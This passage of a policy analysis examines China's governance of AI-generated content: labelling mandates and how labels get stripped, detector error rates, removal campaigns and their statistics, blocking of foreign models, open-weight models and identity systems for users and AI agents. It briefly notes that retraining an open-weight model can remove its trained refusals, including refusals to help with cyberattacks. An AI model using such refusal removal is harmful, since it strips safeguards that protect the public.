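Labels can also disappear after a file leaves the provider. Metadata often gets lost when people share and repost files, and some people deliberately remove both kinds of label, although the rules forbid this and the sale of tools for it. Xinhua's reporters found sellers openly advertising removal services for as little as 9.9 yuan (about $1.40). An official at a provincial computing centre told the reporters that material labelled on one platform could pass unnoticed on another, because platforms differ in their standards and their ability to detect AI-generated content.

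Platforms then have to rely on human reviewers and on software that guesses from the content whether it is AI-generated. Rednote, a lifestyle-sharing platform known in China as Xiaohongshu, is one of the stricter platforms. In February 2026, after realistic Seedance 2.0 videos of public figures caused an outcry, it said it would limit the reach of unlabelled AI posts (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). Rednote has its own reasons to be strict, since its users come for contact with other people. Platforms that earn money from the volume of traffic have less reason to be.

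Even so, a researcher for ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote that month. In early June, after regulators had started another campaign, OCPL still found many on Rednote and on the video channels of the messaging app WeChat. Both findings come from people browsing the platforms, so they show that unlabelled videos were easy to find, but not what share of AI videos lacked a label.

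Platforms also label human work as AI-generated. Rednote and Weibo users complain that the platforms flagged text they had written themselves, often because it followed a popular template. Digital artists have the same trouble, and some now livestream themselves drawing to prove that the work is theirs. OCPL suggests that false accusations and missed AI content reinforce each other, because people who have been falsely accused look for ways to avoid detection, which makes detection worse for everyone.

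Social media platforms outside China also handle mislabelling badly. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of their policies, found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when the platform mislabels human work as AI.

### What detection misses at scale

Platforms are so large that even small error rates produce many mistakes. Rednote, for example, receives over 9 million posts a day. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91 percent on images made entirely by AI but only 55 percent on real images that AI had partly altered.

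Suppose Rednote runs a detector over all its daily posts, of which 900,000 (10 percent) are unlabelled AI content and the other 8.1 million were made by people. Suppose also that the detector mistakes 2 percent of the human posts for AI. The 10 and 2 percent figures are invented. The scores of 91 and 55 percent come from tests on images, and the example treats them as the share of all AI posts that the detector catches.

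When the detector catches 91 percent of AI posts, it misses 81,000 a day, and when it catches 55 percent, it misses 405,000. In both cases it wrongly flags 162,000 human posts a day.

Those wrong flags are about a sixth of all flags at the higher detection rate, and the share grows if unlabelled AI content is rarer. If it made up 1 percent of posts instead of 10, the detector would correctly flag about 82,000 AI posts and wrongly flag 178,000 human posts, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. A platform can therefore trust its detector's flags less as providers and users label more of their AI content.

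Human review could catch the detector's errors, but it is expensive. In the first version of the example, with 91 percent detection, the detector flags 981,000 posts a day. At half a minute per post, reviewing them would take about a thousand people working eight-hour shifts. This assumes reviewers can tell generated images from real ones, and as generated images improve, people may not do much better than the software.

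China's standard specifies the height of label text but sets no minimum accuracy for detecting AI-generated content. OCPL thinks complete accuracy is unachievable, and that regulators tolerate some evasion and use campaigns to limit it.

### Penalties and the regulator's own account

The best-known penalties came on 28 April 2026, when the CAC announced that inspections had found labelling failures in three ByteDance products. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) lists them as the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the character app Maoxiang (Catbox) and Jimeng. Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the statement gave no details.

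ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies, so the case is some evidence that officials will act against a powerful firm for an ordinary violation. It is weaker evidence that violators face serious penalties, because the announcement mentions no fine or suspension. The CAC also didn't say what the products had done wrong. Jimeng's paid tier may have had nothing to do with the violation, since the rules allow unmarked output under certain conditions. Other companies can therefore learn that the CAC is checking, but not which practices to change.

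The pressure extended beyond ByteDance. The CAC had already publicised cases of platforms carrying unlabelled AI content in February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026). In April it began a Qinglang campaign, one of its time-limited enforcement drives, which listed poor labelling among its targets. During the first phase, Huawei added a special check of filing and labelling to its app store, according to the CAC's own account, 网信中国's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026). By September, several phone makers' app stores were rechecking existing apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Control over gatekeepers helps here because four or five companies can recheck most of the Android apps that people in China use.

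Yu's February 2026 article is the fullest official claim of success. He wrote that in the first four months, the main AI services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of text, images, audio and video, and the main platforms added prominent notices to more than 220 million posts.

Both are counts of what companies did, and neither comes with a total for comparison. The 150 billion includes text, and presumably much of it is chatbot answers that nobody posted. The 220 million is about 1.8 million notices a day, on an internet where people upload more than 130 million videos daily. Those notices could cover nearly all the AI content posted or a small part of it. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) puts the number of AI-made audio and video clips produced in 2025 at more than 2 billion, 14 times as many as the year before, but gives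 no figure for how many were published. With growth that fast, the number of labels would have risen steeply even if the share of content labelled had stayed the same.

Yu also cites a survey from the first month of the rules, in which 76.4 percent of respondents said they had clearly noticed more labels and 60 percent found the labels useful for recognising AI content. The secretariat of the committee that issued the technical guidance on labelling ran the survey, so it was in effect assessing its own work. The survey is still the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison in the official account, and it suggests that people did see more labels.

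Viewers can also see a label without understanding it. *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* (张, 2026), an October 2026 commentary in the newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a series of AI-generated boys, all named Xiao Hai, who tearfully told viewers about their poverty and sold goods. Many older viewers bought the goods, and some travelled alone by train to visit a boy who didn't exist. The accounts had labelled their videos as the rules require, but the words were small, and some viewers missed them or didn't know what they meant. The commentary compares the label to a pass that makes fraud look compliant, and a regulator counting labels would record these videos as successes.

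### Labelling duties in Europe and the voluntary standard

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and requires people or organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that summer gave systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the machine-readable requirement (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). That grace period has now ended, and a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

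If the man in Wuhan lived in Lyon and posted his flood clip as a private person, the AI Act would not require him to label it, because Article 2 exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The provider would have to add a machine-readable mark but not a visible label. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society, but it lists prominent markings on deepfakes as only one way to do so. China's rules therefore cover more parties, but the EU is stricter about the marks, which must be robust, whereas China accepts ordinary metadata and makes the stronger watermark optional. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code of practical steps for meeting the EU's marking and labelling duties.

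Before these duties applied, labelling in Europe and the United States depended largely on companies' promises and on C2PA, a technical standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The standard lets a tool attach a record of a file's origin that platforms can read. OpenAI, Google and other companies have adopted it voluntarily. Like the Chinese implicit label, it helps only if the record stays attached and the platform acts on it.

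Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested how well this worked in October 2025 by posting 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the standard's main promoters, said that some platforms read the record internally without showing it to users.

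Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 files and reported the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 percent. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

A third test came in September 2026, seven weeks after Article 50 began to apply. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, posted them on four platforms and checked for labels a day later. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61 percent. Instagram labelled 82 percent, YouTube 63, TikTok 59 and X 41. Free tools could read a machine-readable signal in 15 of the 17 files, so many of the missing labels were due to platforms not acting on a signal they had. The platforms also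 commonly stripped the signals after upload, which makes it harder for other platforms to identify the content if it is reposted.

The March and September tests suggest a large improvement on Instagram and a smaller one on TikTok and YouTube. The comparison is rough, because the tests used files from different tools and the September test included at most one image and one video from each tool.

These experiments cover the easy case, where nobody has tried to hide anything. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 posts that platforms recommended to new accounts. Of the AI-generated and 3D-rendered posts, 58 percent had a platform label or a visible disclosure in the picture. But among realistic fakes found in searches on subjects such as war, floods and politics, only 14 of 43 (33 percent) had a platform label. With so few posts, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere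 from about 20 to 47 percent. The median view count for all the deepfakes in the sample was 160,000.

Partial labelling could also make deception easier if it covers honest creators' content and misses that of dishonest ones. Some of the studies Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that people who are used to seeing labels become more inclined to believe misleading AI content that has none.

### Whether compulsion has raised labelling rates

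Centralized control has very probably made AI oversight easier in China, but nobody has published a measurement of how much. A company that generates images there now labels them unless a customer asks otherwise, and inspectors can punish it if it doesn't. The survey and the spread of labelling tools across platforms also suggest this. The official figures include no labelling rate from before or after the rules. OCPL shows that unlabelled content gets through at every stage but does not estimate how much.

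The rise in labelling in Europe and the United States weakens the argument that it had to be compulsory. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found in June 2025 that 42 percent of AI content on TikTok had a label in one round of data collection and 59 percent in another, and that creators had applied nearly all the labels. By August 2026, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, creators applied only about 40 percent of the labels on TikTok and Instagram, and platforms added the rest automatically. Most of that change happened before any European duty took effect. But the change wasn't purely voluntary, since companies could see that EU and Californian laws were coming and had reason to prepare.

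Little of China's labelling system depends on controlling what people read. A democracy can also require providers to mark their output, app stores to check, and platforms to ask users before they post whether their content is AI-generated. India and South Korea, both democracies, had adopted labelling rules or were about to when Indicator published its second audit. China's detailed duties came into force about a year before the EU's. Information control helps mainly by keeping most people on domestic services that have to add labels, and the VPN route to Seedance limits even that. It does little for detection, where the hard part is telling real pictures from generated ones.

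Repeating the September test in China could settle the question of labelling rates cheaply. It would mean posting a few dozen files made with the main Chinese AI tools on Douyin, Rednote, Weibo and Bilibili, then checking for labels a day later. Comparing Douyin with TikTok would be particularly useful, because ByteDance developed both and they operate under different laws. But Indicator ran its test by posting AI content without declaring it. Anyone who did that in China would break the user's duty to declare, and the rules make no exception for research. The CAC and the platforms could run the test themselves, and Yu has promised further inspections of how platforms apply the rules.

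## Removing content and blocking foreign services

Labels leave AI-generated content online. To remove content, the Chinese state relies on the platforms that carry it. Since 2017 the Cybersecurity Law has required a platform that finds banned material to stop it spreading, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* (Wang, 2022) describes a system built around this duty. In the United States, by contrast, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. One exception is the Take It Down Act, which since May 2026 has given American platforms 48 hours to remove sexual images, including AI-made ones, after a victim complains. Chinese platforms have to look for such images without waiting for a complaint.

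Platforms therefore handle most public complaints about online content. In August 2025 the Chinese public filed 19.46 million reports of pornography, gambling, rumours and other harmful material, according to 新华社's *今年8月全国受理网络违法和不良信息举报1946.4万件* (2025). Platforms received 18.4 million of them, local cyberspace offices 635,000 and the national reporting centre 426,000.

### How a Qinglang campaign runs

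The CAC uses its Qinglang campaigns to tell platforms what to look for. It ran more than 60 from 2021 to 2025, according to an article by its director, Zhuang Rongwen, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items*.

The 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI followed the usual routine, starting with a list of targets. According to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), the CAC announced a four-month drive on 30 April against disinformation, content that harms minors, distorted versions of classic literature and "digital swill", its term for low-grade AI content. Until early July officials concentrated on products, targeting unfiled models, apps with weak filters and "data poisoning", which means planting false material where AI systems will pick it up. They then moved on to what people post.

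Provincial offices chose their own methods. According to the CAC's statement on the first phase, Beijing combined platforms' self-checks with official patrols, automated scans and public tips. Jiangsu opened a reporting channel for five kinds of violation. Over the summer Zhejiang advised its main platforms one by one, and Shanghai told platforms to audit themselves and gave the public a guide to AI risks.

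Douyin, Weibo, Rednote and seven others then reported that they had enlarged their databases of faces, voices and known violations, and together published 46 notices about their work. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, reported blocking people from using its AI to write viruses and phishing software. This was one of the few parts of the campaign that addressed the kind of misuse that worries safety researchers, but the CAC did not say how many attempts MiniMax blocked.

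Finally, the CAC announced totals and sample cases. Its 2 September statement describes accounts that invented disaster scenes, put public figures' faces on vulgar dancers, or made videos of pregnant children. The CAC masked the account names with asterisks and didn't give the penalty for any of them, so outsiders can't check the cases and other users learn only roughly what to avoid.

Regulators then move on to the next campaign. Many of the 2026 targets were also targets in 2025, when the CAC ran a three-month campaign against unlawful AI apps, poor labelling, impersonation, rumours and pornography (China Daily, 2025). The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* calls the campaign annual. Violations evidently continued after the first round, though AI tools were spreading so fast that there would have been many new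 offenders however well that round worked.

Air pollution provides better evidence on what happens after a campaign, because people can measure it. Before the 2008 Olympics, Beijing closed factories and took cars off the road. Chen, Jin, Kumar and Shi (2013) found in *The Promise of Beijing* that the air improved during the Games and for a while afterwards, but that much of the gain had faded by October 2009. A campaign can therefore have a large effect that shrinks once officials stop concentrating on it. The effects of a campaign against AI content may last longer, because platforms can keep the filters they build for it, whereas closed factories reopen.

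Some removal campaigns become permanent. In January 2026 the broadcasting regulator started removing "AI-altered" versions of classic novels, historical dramas and revolutionary films, and from 1 February it made the removals routine work, with monthly totals.

### Removal totals and what they measure

The 2025 figures below come from Jiang's *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (2025), and the February 2026 figures come from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). The rest come from the CAC's two statements.

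| Drive | Products, sites and apps | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misuse, first phase, April to 20 June 2025 | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 |
| Unlabelled AI content, announced February 2026 | None reported | Over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| AI misuse, first phase, 30 April to 6 July 2026 | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| AI misuse, second phase, to 2 September 2026 | Over 2,400 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |

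In the first phase of 2026 officials also took down more than 1,300 AI-related goods from online shops and nine open-source datasets.

These figures are all counts of what enforcers did. Enforcers removed about 11.6 million items over the 125 days of the two 2026 phases, or roughly 93,000 a day. People in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, so that is about seven removals for every 10,000 videos. The true share is lower, because the removals include text and pictures while the 130 million covers only video.

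A small share does not necessarily mean the campaign failed, since most videos break no rule. The published totals are consistent with the campaign having caught about 70 percent of unlawful AI content if such content made up one in 1,000 uploads (130,000 a day), or about 7 percent if it made up one in 100.

A comparison with AI content alone has the same problem. Chinese users produced 2 billion AI-made clips in 2025, or about 5.5 million a day. If every removed item had been an AI-made clip, and production had not grown since, the campaign would have removed 1.7 percent of them. China Daily's *China records over 1 billion online audiovisual users* (2026) also reports that more than half of the people surveyed regularly watched AI-generated short videos. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* makes a similar comparison for the February drive, whose 540,000 removals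 equal well under 1 percent of one day's uploads to TikTok and Meta's platforms.

Removals per day were about five times as high in the first phase of 2026 as in the first phase of 2025. But platforms would still have removed a smaller share of unlawful AI content if the total grew more than fivefold, which is plausible given how fast AI clips are multiplying.

The broadcasting regulator's monthly series has the same ambiguity. 第一财经's *清理违规视频近7600条 6月“AI魔改”视频治理成果公布* (2026) reported that platforms removed nearly 7,600 AI-altered videos in June 2026, and 新华网's *全国重点网络视听平台清理违规视频13300余条，7月“AI魔改”视频治理成果近日公布* (2026) put the July total at more than 13,300. The start of the CAC's summer phase or the school holidays might explain the jump. But the total was still nearly 13,000 in September, after the campaign had ended and schools had reopened, according to 第一财经's *9月清理“AI魔改”违规视频近1.3万条 处置违规账号30余个*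 (2026), so neither explanation is enough by itself.

Totals from different drives may also count some of the same posts. Around the time of the February drive on unlabelled content, the CAC's Lunar New Year clean-up removed more than 708,000 items, including AI-made falsehoods, according to Asia Business Daily's *98,000 Zimeiti Accounts Sanctioned En Masse*.

Zhuang uses the same kind of evidence for all Qinglang campaigns. He reports 828 million items removed and action against 170 million accounts in five years, and concludes that harmful tendencies online have been "effectively curbed". That is about 450,000 items a day, but removals would also be high if the system had failed to discourage violations.

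The closest thing to an official trend measure is the count of public reports, which covers all harmful content rather than AI alone and depends on how many people bother to report. The August 2025 count was nearly flat, 1.9 percent lower than a year earlier and 3.9 percent higher than in July.

No independent body appears to publish a regular measure of AI rumours or deepfake fraud in China. RSIS (2025), a Singapore research institute, describes conditions that favour falsehoods on short-video platforms, such as how little it takes to post and how persuasive video is, but does not measure the problem.

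Since 2021 YouTube has published an outcome measure called the "violative view rate", which estimates the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules. Reviewers check a sample of views, including views of videos that nobody has reported. By the company's own figures, the rate fell from more than 0.6 percent in late 2017 to less than 0.2 percent in late 2020. The rate needs an outside audit because YouTube is assessing itself against its own rules, but it would show if violations rose along with removals. The CAC publishes counts of removals, but it could order Douyin to publish the same measure for AI content, and it has more power to demand the data than any democratic regulator.

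### How centralized the enforcement is

The provincial figures from 2025 suggest that even the counting was poorly coordinated. Beijing's office handled 26 reports through its new channel. Jiangsu dealt with 163 risky web domains, according to Xiong's *The Label Mandate*. Shanghai had removed more than 820,000 posts by 12 June, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). That is 85 percent of the national total announced eight days later. Platforms in Zhejiang intercepted more than 25.5 million pieces of information and user queries, about 26 times that national total. Each province was evidently counting something different, so the CAC cannot compare their performance from these numbers.

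Businesses also have some freedom in how they carry out orders. OCPL describes the system as a network of "semi-autonomous governance units". ChinaTalk observes that no Chinese platform wants to be the strictest enforcer while its rivals let content flow. A campaign helps because it puts the same pressure on all the big platforms at once, so none loses users by acting first. This is an advantage of central direction, although a democracy could get the same effect from a law with a common deadline.

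Control looks looser still in parts of the AI industry where local governments have money at stake. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, argue that local governments steer AI firms largely with subsidies, tax breaks and grants, and enforce rules selectively. Shenzhen, for example, sets aside up to 500 million yuan (about $69 million) a year for developing and training models. Officials whose careers depend partly on growth have little reason to drive a leading AI firm away with inspections.

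Cheng and Lim's cases show how this can affect safety, because local governments gave permission before national approval or scrutiny came. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on liability for such vehicles. More than 400 were operating by 2024, when one of them hit a pedestrian and prompted new questions about safety and insurance. In Shenzhen the delivery company Meituan ran commercial drone trials for about two years before the national aviation regulator approved them. Shaanxi province also let the retailer JD.com test delivery drones before the central government made the province an official pilot.

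Companies also work to maintain these relationships. Cheng and Lim cite a study by Fang and colleagues that found Chinese firms spend more on entertainment and donations when a new local leader takes office. The study used 6,541 annual observations of firms.

Cheng and Lim chose these examples, which involve vehicles and drones, to illustrate an argument, so they don't show how common the pattern is, and Cheng and Lim don't try to measure results. Still, the examples contrast with the Qinglang campaigns, where local officials had little reason to resist orders to remove AI-made videos of pregnant children because their careers didn't benefit from them. An order to hold back a successful AI laboratory would meet more resistance, so the speed with which China removes content is weak evidence that Beijing could make a favoured company delay a dangerous model.

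### Blocking foreign models

Platform liability works only on companies within the state's reach, so China also controls the network border. Its filtering system, often called the Great Firewall, blocks foreign sites by interfering with the addresses and connections that devices use to reach them. The 2023 regulation on generative AI extends this control to AI services offered from abroad. If one breaks Chinese rules, the CAC must tell the responsible bodies to take technical measures against it. In the month the regulation took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese app store.

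American models are absent from daily life in China partly because of American companies' own policies. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it cut off Chinese developers who were using its models through its programming interface.

A VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country, can get a user past the firewall. In her 2018 book *Censored*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts explains why this doesn't defeat the system. Blocking creates what she calls friction, meaning that information takes more time, money and effort to reach, and most people won't go to that trouble for something they don't badly want. She cites a 2015 survey that found only about 5 percent of urban internet users in China used a VPN. Commercial surveys have given figures several times higher, probably because they recruit people who are more active online. Respondents in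 any of these surveys also have a reason to deny using a VPN, because using an unapproved one is illegal.

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) supports Roberts on the importance of demand. The researchers gave students at universities in Beijing free access to an uncensored internet. About half never activated it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. When the researchers temporarily rewarded some of the students for reading foreign news, many continued after the rewards stopped, so blocking had been keeping out information that students would have valued but did not know they wanted.

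Demand also explains when friction fails to keep people off blocked services. When China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users were already in the habit of using it. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that many of them got VPNs and then also joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years.

A useful AI model may be more like Instagram than like foreign news, because people want it for their work every day. Italy provided a small test in 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and the company withdrew ChatGPT for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways round the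 block rose at the same time. Getting round a block is harder in China because of its firewall, and fewer Chinese users will try because they have several good domestic chatbots, while Italians had none of similar quality to ChatGPT.

Some foreign AI content gets into China anyway. ChinaTalk reports that clips made with OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo are popular on Chinese social media and usually the funniest, because many Chinese models avoid anything subversive. The clips may have been made abroad and reposted, but Chinese platforms still have to deal with them, and foreign companies don't add the metadata that Chinese rules require.

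The Italian case also shows that a democracy can block a particular AI service. OpenAI returned to Italy after adding privacy notices and an age check. In early 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator had the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek suspend new downloads until it changed its handling of personal data. Each order covered one service and gave reasons that the company could address or challenge in court. China's blocking is much broader, so its regulators do not have to examine most foreign models. But they also cannot make those models safer, and the minority who still use them have no protection from Chinese rules.

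### Open-weight models

Open-weight models make both blocking foreign services and holding platforms liable less effective. Chinese AI rules mostly apply to whoever offers a service to the public. When a person downloads a model and runs it on a private computer, the CAC has no provider to summon, no platform can close the person's account, and no one else maintains a filter.

The state can still act against the sites that host the files. For example, officials took down nine datasets in the spring of 2026, but that is few compared with 14,000 apps and other AI products, and the CAC mentioned no open-weight models. Removing a file from a site also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

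Restrictions that a company has trained into a model can disappear just as quickly. DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. The next month Perplexity, an American search company, published a version called R1 1776, which it had retrained to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid. The same technique can remove a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack. A state that wants to control open-weight models therefore has to act before their release.

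On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or published papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

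The exemption is sensible, because no licence can recall a published model. The simplified licence matters more for oversight. If it applies to new open-weight releases, officials will have their first formal opportunity to stop a model before it spreads abroad. How much that helps depends on what they check. The ministry lists preventing misuse as one aim, but also says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. An export rule also does not cover releases inside China.

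### Russia, Iran and Vietnam

Other authoritarian states have tried to control their networks, and the results help distinguish the desire to control information from the ability to do it. The evidence comes from social media and messaging rather than AI.

Russia is the most useful case because, under the same ruler, its attempts to restrict foreign services succeeded much more often once it had the right equipment. In April 2018 the communications regulator ordered operators to block the messaging app Telegram. They blocked millions of internet addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, which broke unrelated shops and services, while Telegram kept working. The regulator gave up in June 2020. A 2019 law required operators to install equipment that lets the regulator filter traffic directly. Russia used it to slow Twitter in 2021, and in 2024 it slowed YouTube so much that many viewers left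 for domestic services.

Iran has punished people harshly for what they say online, but has had less success moving them off foreign services. It blocked Telegram in 2018, when about 40 million Iranians used it, and many kept using it through VPNs. It blocked Instagram and WhatsApp during the protests of 2022, then lifted the ban on WhatsApp in December 2024. Iranian substitutes were unpopular, partly because users suspected the state of reading their messages. China had large domestic platforms before it blocked most foreign ones, so its users lost less. An authoritarian government without good local AI models would probably have Iran's problem if it tried to block American or Chinese ones.

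Vietnam never built a firewall like China's, and most of its people use Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The government instead pressures those companies to remove content. Reuters reported that in early 2020 state-owned telecoms firms took Facebook's local servers offline for several weeks, badly slowing the site, until the company agreed to remove more posts that the government considered hostile to the state. Vietnamese officials have since reported that the big platforms comply with more than 90 percent of their removal requests. This figure too measures outputs, and the officials choose which requests to make. But it suggests that a state can control content without owning the platforms, provided it controls the network and the companies want access to its market.

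## Tying online accounts to verified identities

Tying accounts to verified identities lets officials act against the person who wrote a post as well as remove it. Removal alone does not stop that person from posting again. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun describe how the state manages content by managing users and also uses content to identify users.

Verified identities could help AI oversight in four ways. Police who find a harmful deepfake could look up who posted it. Operators of companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, could turn children away. Platforms could cap the number of accounts each person holds, which would make it harder to run many accounts with software. Bans would also last longer if people couldn't return under a new name.

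Tracing a deepfake requires a name, but checking that a chatbot user is old enough requires only proof of age, and enforcing a ban or a cap requires only recognising the same person when they return. A government that builds one system for all four purposes therefore collects more information than most of them need.

### Real-name registration in China

In December 2011, Beijing's city government told microblog users to register under their real names. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires services that let people publish or send messages to collect users' real identities and refuse anyone who won't provide one. Users can still post under a nickname, since only the platform has to know who they are.

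Most people verify an account with a phone number. Chinese phone companies must check a customer's identity document before activating a number, and since December 2019 they have also had to scan the customer's face. If the man in Wuhan posts his fake flood video, the police can get his number from the platform and his name from the phone company. The regulation on synthetic media also applies the real-name requirement to AI tools.

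This chain fails when the person posting didn't register the number, as with rented or stolen accounts. The police ministry's cybersecurity bureau acknowledges the problem, which officials call "real name but not the real person".

Real-name rules also gave platforms a reason to collect personal data. The official drafting note for the newer identity service, described below, says the service should reduce the excessive collection and storage of citizens' data by platforms that cite these rules as justification.

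### The national network identity service

Six government bodies issued the measures that created this service, and it has operated under them since 15 July 2025. The Ministry of Public Security runs it. A person goes through the following steps:

1. The person downloads the government's app, lets the phone read the chip in an identity card, and scans their face. A parent must apply for a child under 14.
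2. The service checks these against official records and issues an "internet code" and an "internet certificate", to use the English terms given by Wang (2025), in *New measure to ensure online safety*. The code is a string of letters and digits that contains no readable personal details. The certificate carries the code and serves as proof of identity.
3. When the person signs up to an app such as Douyin, they can choose to verify through the service instead of giving the app their details.
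4. The service tells the app whether the check succeeded, and the app opens the account.

Zheng Fang, a professor at Tsinghua University, compares the code to an identity card number because both are unique and never change. Unlike the card number, the code doesn't reveal the holder's date of birth, sex or place of registration.

The 2025 measures limit what an app can see. If the law requires an app to check identities but not to store identity documents, the service may send only the result of the check. If a law requires the app to hold identity details, the service may send the minimum once the user agrees. The service can also tell an app that a user is a minor or an older person, which is all that a companion chatbot would need. Joining is voluntary, and apps must treat people who verify in other ways equally.

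The rules limit the police less than they limit the apps. They restrict the service to necessary data and bar other uses without the person's separate consent, but other laws can override both the consent requirement and the duty to inform users. The rules leave the storage period to the user agreement.

| Who | With phone registration | With the identity service |
|---|---|---|
| The app | Holds a phone number and sometimes a name and identity number | Holds a confirmation, and a name only if a law requires it or the user agrees |
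| The police | Can find the person behind an account by asking the app and the phone company | Run the service that does the checking, and could see which apps a person verifies with, and when, if it keeps those records |

The police could already identify most users, so the service changes less about any single account than critics sometimes imply. But it adds a single place from which the state could see a person's accounts across many apps. In a post that Weibo later removed, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, made a similar objection to the 2024 draft and compared it to the health-code apps of the COVID years.

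About 6 million people had enrolled just before the measures took effect. By July 2026, according to the police bureau, 40 million had enrolled and the service had carried out 280 million authentications for over 530 apps, mini-programs and websites. WeChat, Weibo, Douyin, Taobao and Rednote all accept it, as do the six largest state banks and the government service apps of 17 provinces and cities.

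Enrolment is growing fast, but the 40 million people enrolled are under 4 percent of China's internet users, and their 280 million authentications average seven each. Most real-name checks in China therefore still rely on phone numbers. Enrolment may not stay low, because 25 laws, regulations and policy documents now mention the service, and some encourage using it ahead of other methods.

### The November 2026 rules and AI agents

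On 27 November 2026 the CAC and ten other bodies published rules on "distributed digital identity", which take effect on 1 March 2027. The text on 网信中国, the CAC's official account, describes an identity whose details users manage themselves. It is meant to work across platforms, banks, tax offices and customs. Each identity has an identifier, a pair of cryptographic keys and credentials, which are digital versions of documents such as degree certificates. Others can use a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, to check that a credential is genuine, and the holder can choose to show only part of the credential.

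Before the ledger issues an identity to an individual, the police verify the applicant through the network identity service or other channels. The state also decides who runs the ledger, since the operator needs the CAC's authorisation, and all participants must use the authorised service. The final text drops the June 2026 draft's phrase "real-name identity credentials" but keeps the police check.

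The rules mention AI agents, which act online on someone's behalf, in a single sentence. Article 34 encourages using these identities to identify agents, so that agents can trust and work with one another. The rules list individuals, public bodies, companies and other organisations, and industrial equipment and goods as possible identity holders. They name an authority to verify each of these, but none to verify agents. They also don't require anyone to register an agent, and they set no penalty for running one without an identity. The CAC's published questions and answers don't mention agents, but its summary of the rules lists identifying them among the encouraged uses.

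A person might still be able to link an agent to a verified identity. Article 12 lets users issue their own credentials authorising someone to use their data or handle business for them, and an agent could presumably carry one. A shop could then check whose authority the agent had. That would help with honest agents, whose owners want others to accept them, but the owner of a dishonest agent would have no reason to issue the credential.

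Officials argue that the system protects privacy because people will manage their own identities, disclose only what they choose and authorise each use precisely. The rules partly support this by barring companies that provide identity services from unnecessarily linking a person's identifier to their other account data, or from using records of identity checks for profiling or advertising.

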